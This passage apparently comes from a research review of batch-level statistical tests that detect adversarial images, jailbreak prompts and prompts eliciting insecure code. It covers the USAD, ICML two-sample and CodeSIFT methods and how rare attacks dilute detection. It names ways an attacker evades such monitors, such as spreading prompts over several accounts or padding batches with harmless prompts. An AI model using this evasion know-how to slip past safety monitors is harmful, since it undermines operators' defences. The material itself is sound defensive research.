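Earlier tests of this kind mainly compared the average features of the two sets and needed large batches. One flagged 91% of adversarial batches of 100 images but only 59% of batches of 20. USAD also compares how widely the features spread and how they respond to small random changes, an idea similar to Gradient Cuff's. In one setting, where each pixel could change by up to 4 levels, it flagged nearly every adversarial batch of ten images. Zhou and colleagues report that it also withstood an adaptive attack, but the history of earlier detectors is a good reason to wait for tests by other researchers.

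*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* (ICML 2026) applies a two-sample test to the target language model's activations. The test needs an attack-free reference set but no examples of attacks. It scores how anomalous a batch is and identifies the features that distinguish the batch from the reference set. On a collection of jailbreaks for Llama 3, it detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests. It also separated the jailbreaks into direct requests and requests surrounded by elaborate text. Benign prompts divide the same way, so the division alone can't indicate malice.

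### A test for batches of coding prompts

Quinzan, Munir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions*, present CodeSIFT, which looks for prompts that lead a model to write insecure code. The model writes N completions for each prompt z. CodeSIFT then estimates how far the model's weights would move if training gave each completion slightly more importance:

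s(z) = (ε/N) Σᵢ ‖ H⁻¹ gᵢ ‖

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the model's loss on completion i, H describes how sharply the loss curves around the current weights, and ε is the small extra importance. H is too large to calculate exactly, so CodeSIFT approximates it from a sample of public code. The reasoning is that insecure completions are unusual in the training data and so would require a larger change to the weights.

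Welch's t-test compares the batch's average score with the reference's:

t = (m₁ − m₀) / √( v₁/n₁ + v₀/n₀ )

where m, v and n are the mean, variance and number of scores, with 1 for the batch and 0 for the reference. CodeSIFT flags the batch if a value of t this high would be sufficiently unlikely without a real difference.

Quinzan and colleagues wrote 400 malicious and 400 benign prompts and tested three coding models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. For the half of the malicious prompts that concerned logins and access control, the AUROC rose from roughly 0.6–0.85 at the lowest share of malicious prompts tested to close to 1 when they made up 40–50% of the batch. For prompts about cloud systems and networks, the AUROC peaked at 0.88–0.98, depending on the model. The false-alarm rate stayed close to the chosen level for levels between 1% and 9%. Detection was weaker for small batches, and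 the test doesn't identify which prompts in a batch are malicious.

Neither language-model test measures how often answers are unsafe. The ICML test uses activations, while CodeSIFT samples completions but uses only their gradients and has no guard to judge the code. So their results don't show whether the unsafe-response ratio would work better across a batch than on single prompts.

### Rare attacks and ordinary changes in traffic

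Real traffic contains far fewer attacks than CodeSIFT's test batches. Suppose malicious prompts score one standard deviation higher than benign ones on average, and the reference set is very large. If a share λ of the batch is malicious, the batch's average rises by only λ standard deviations. To detect this 80% of the time with a 5% false-alarm rate, the batch needs roughly

n = 6.2 / λ²

prompts:

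| Malicious share of the batch | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 25 |
| 10% | 620 |
| 1% | 62,000 |
| 0.1% | 6.2 million |

An operator can reduce the dilution by testing each account's prompts separately, since most of a persistent attacker's prompts may be malicious. The attacker can respond by using several accounts or adding harmless prompts, which makes the attack slower and more expensive but doesn't prevent it. A single successful prompt would also rarely be enough to flag a batch.

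Larger batches also make the test more sensitive to harmless changes. If a new group of users raises the average score by a tenth of a standard deviation, a batch of 620 prompts will trigger the alarm about 80% of the time, the same rate as if 10% of the prompts were malicious. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their test detects any change in the features it measures, including benign changes. CodeSIFT's accurate false-alarm rate doesn't cover this case, because its benign batches come from the same handwritten collection as its reference.

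The reference set should therefore resemble real traffic. In *Beyond AUROC*, thresholds carried over better between two collections of real users' prompts than from Dolly to either one. Dolly's thresholds produced excess false alarms on WildChat, and removing prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference, so most of the excess came from other prompts. But a reference set built from real traffic may contain attacks, most likely the ones that existing detectors miss.
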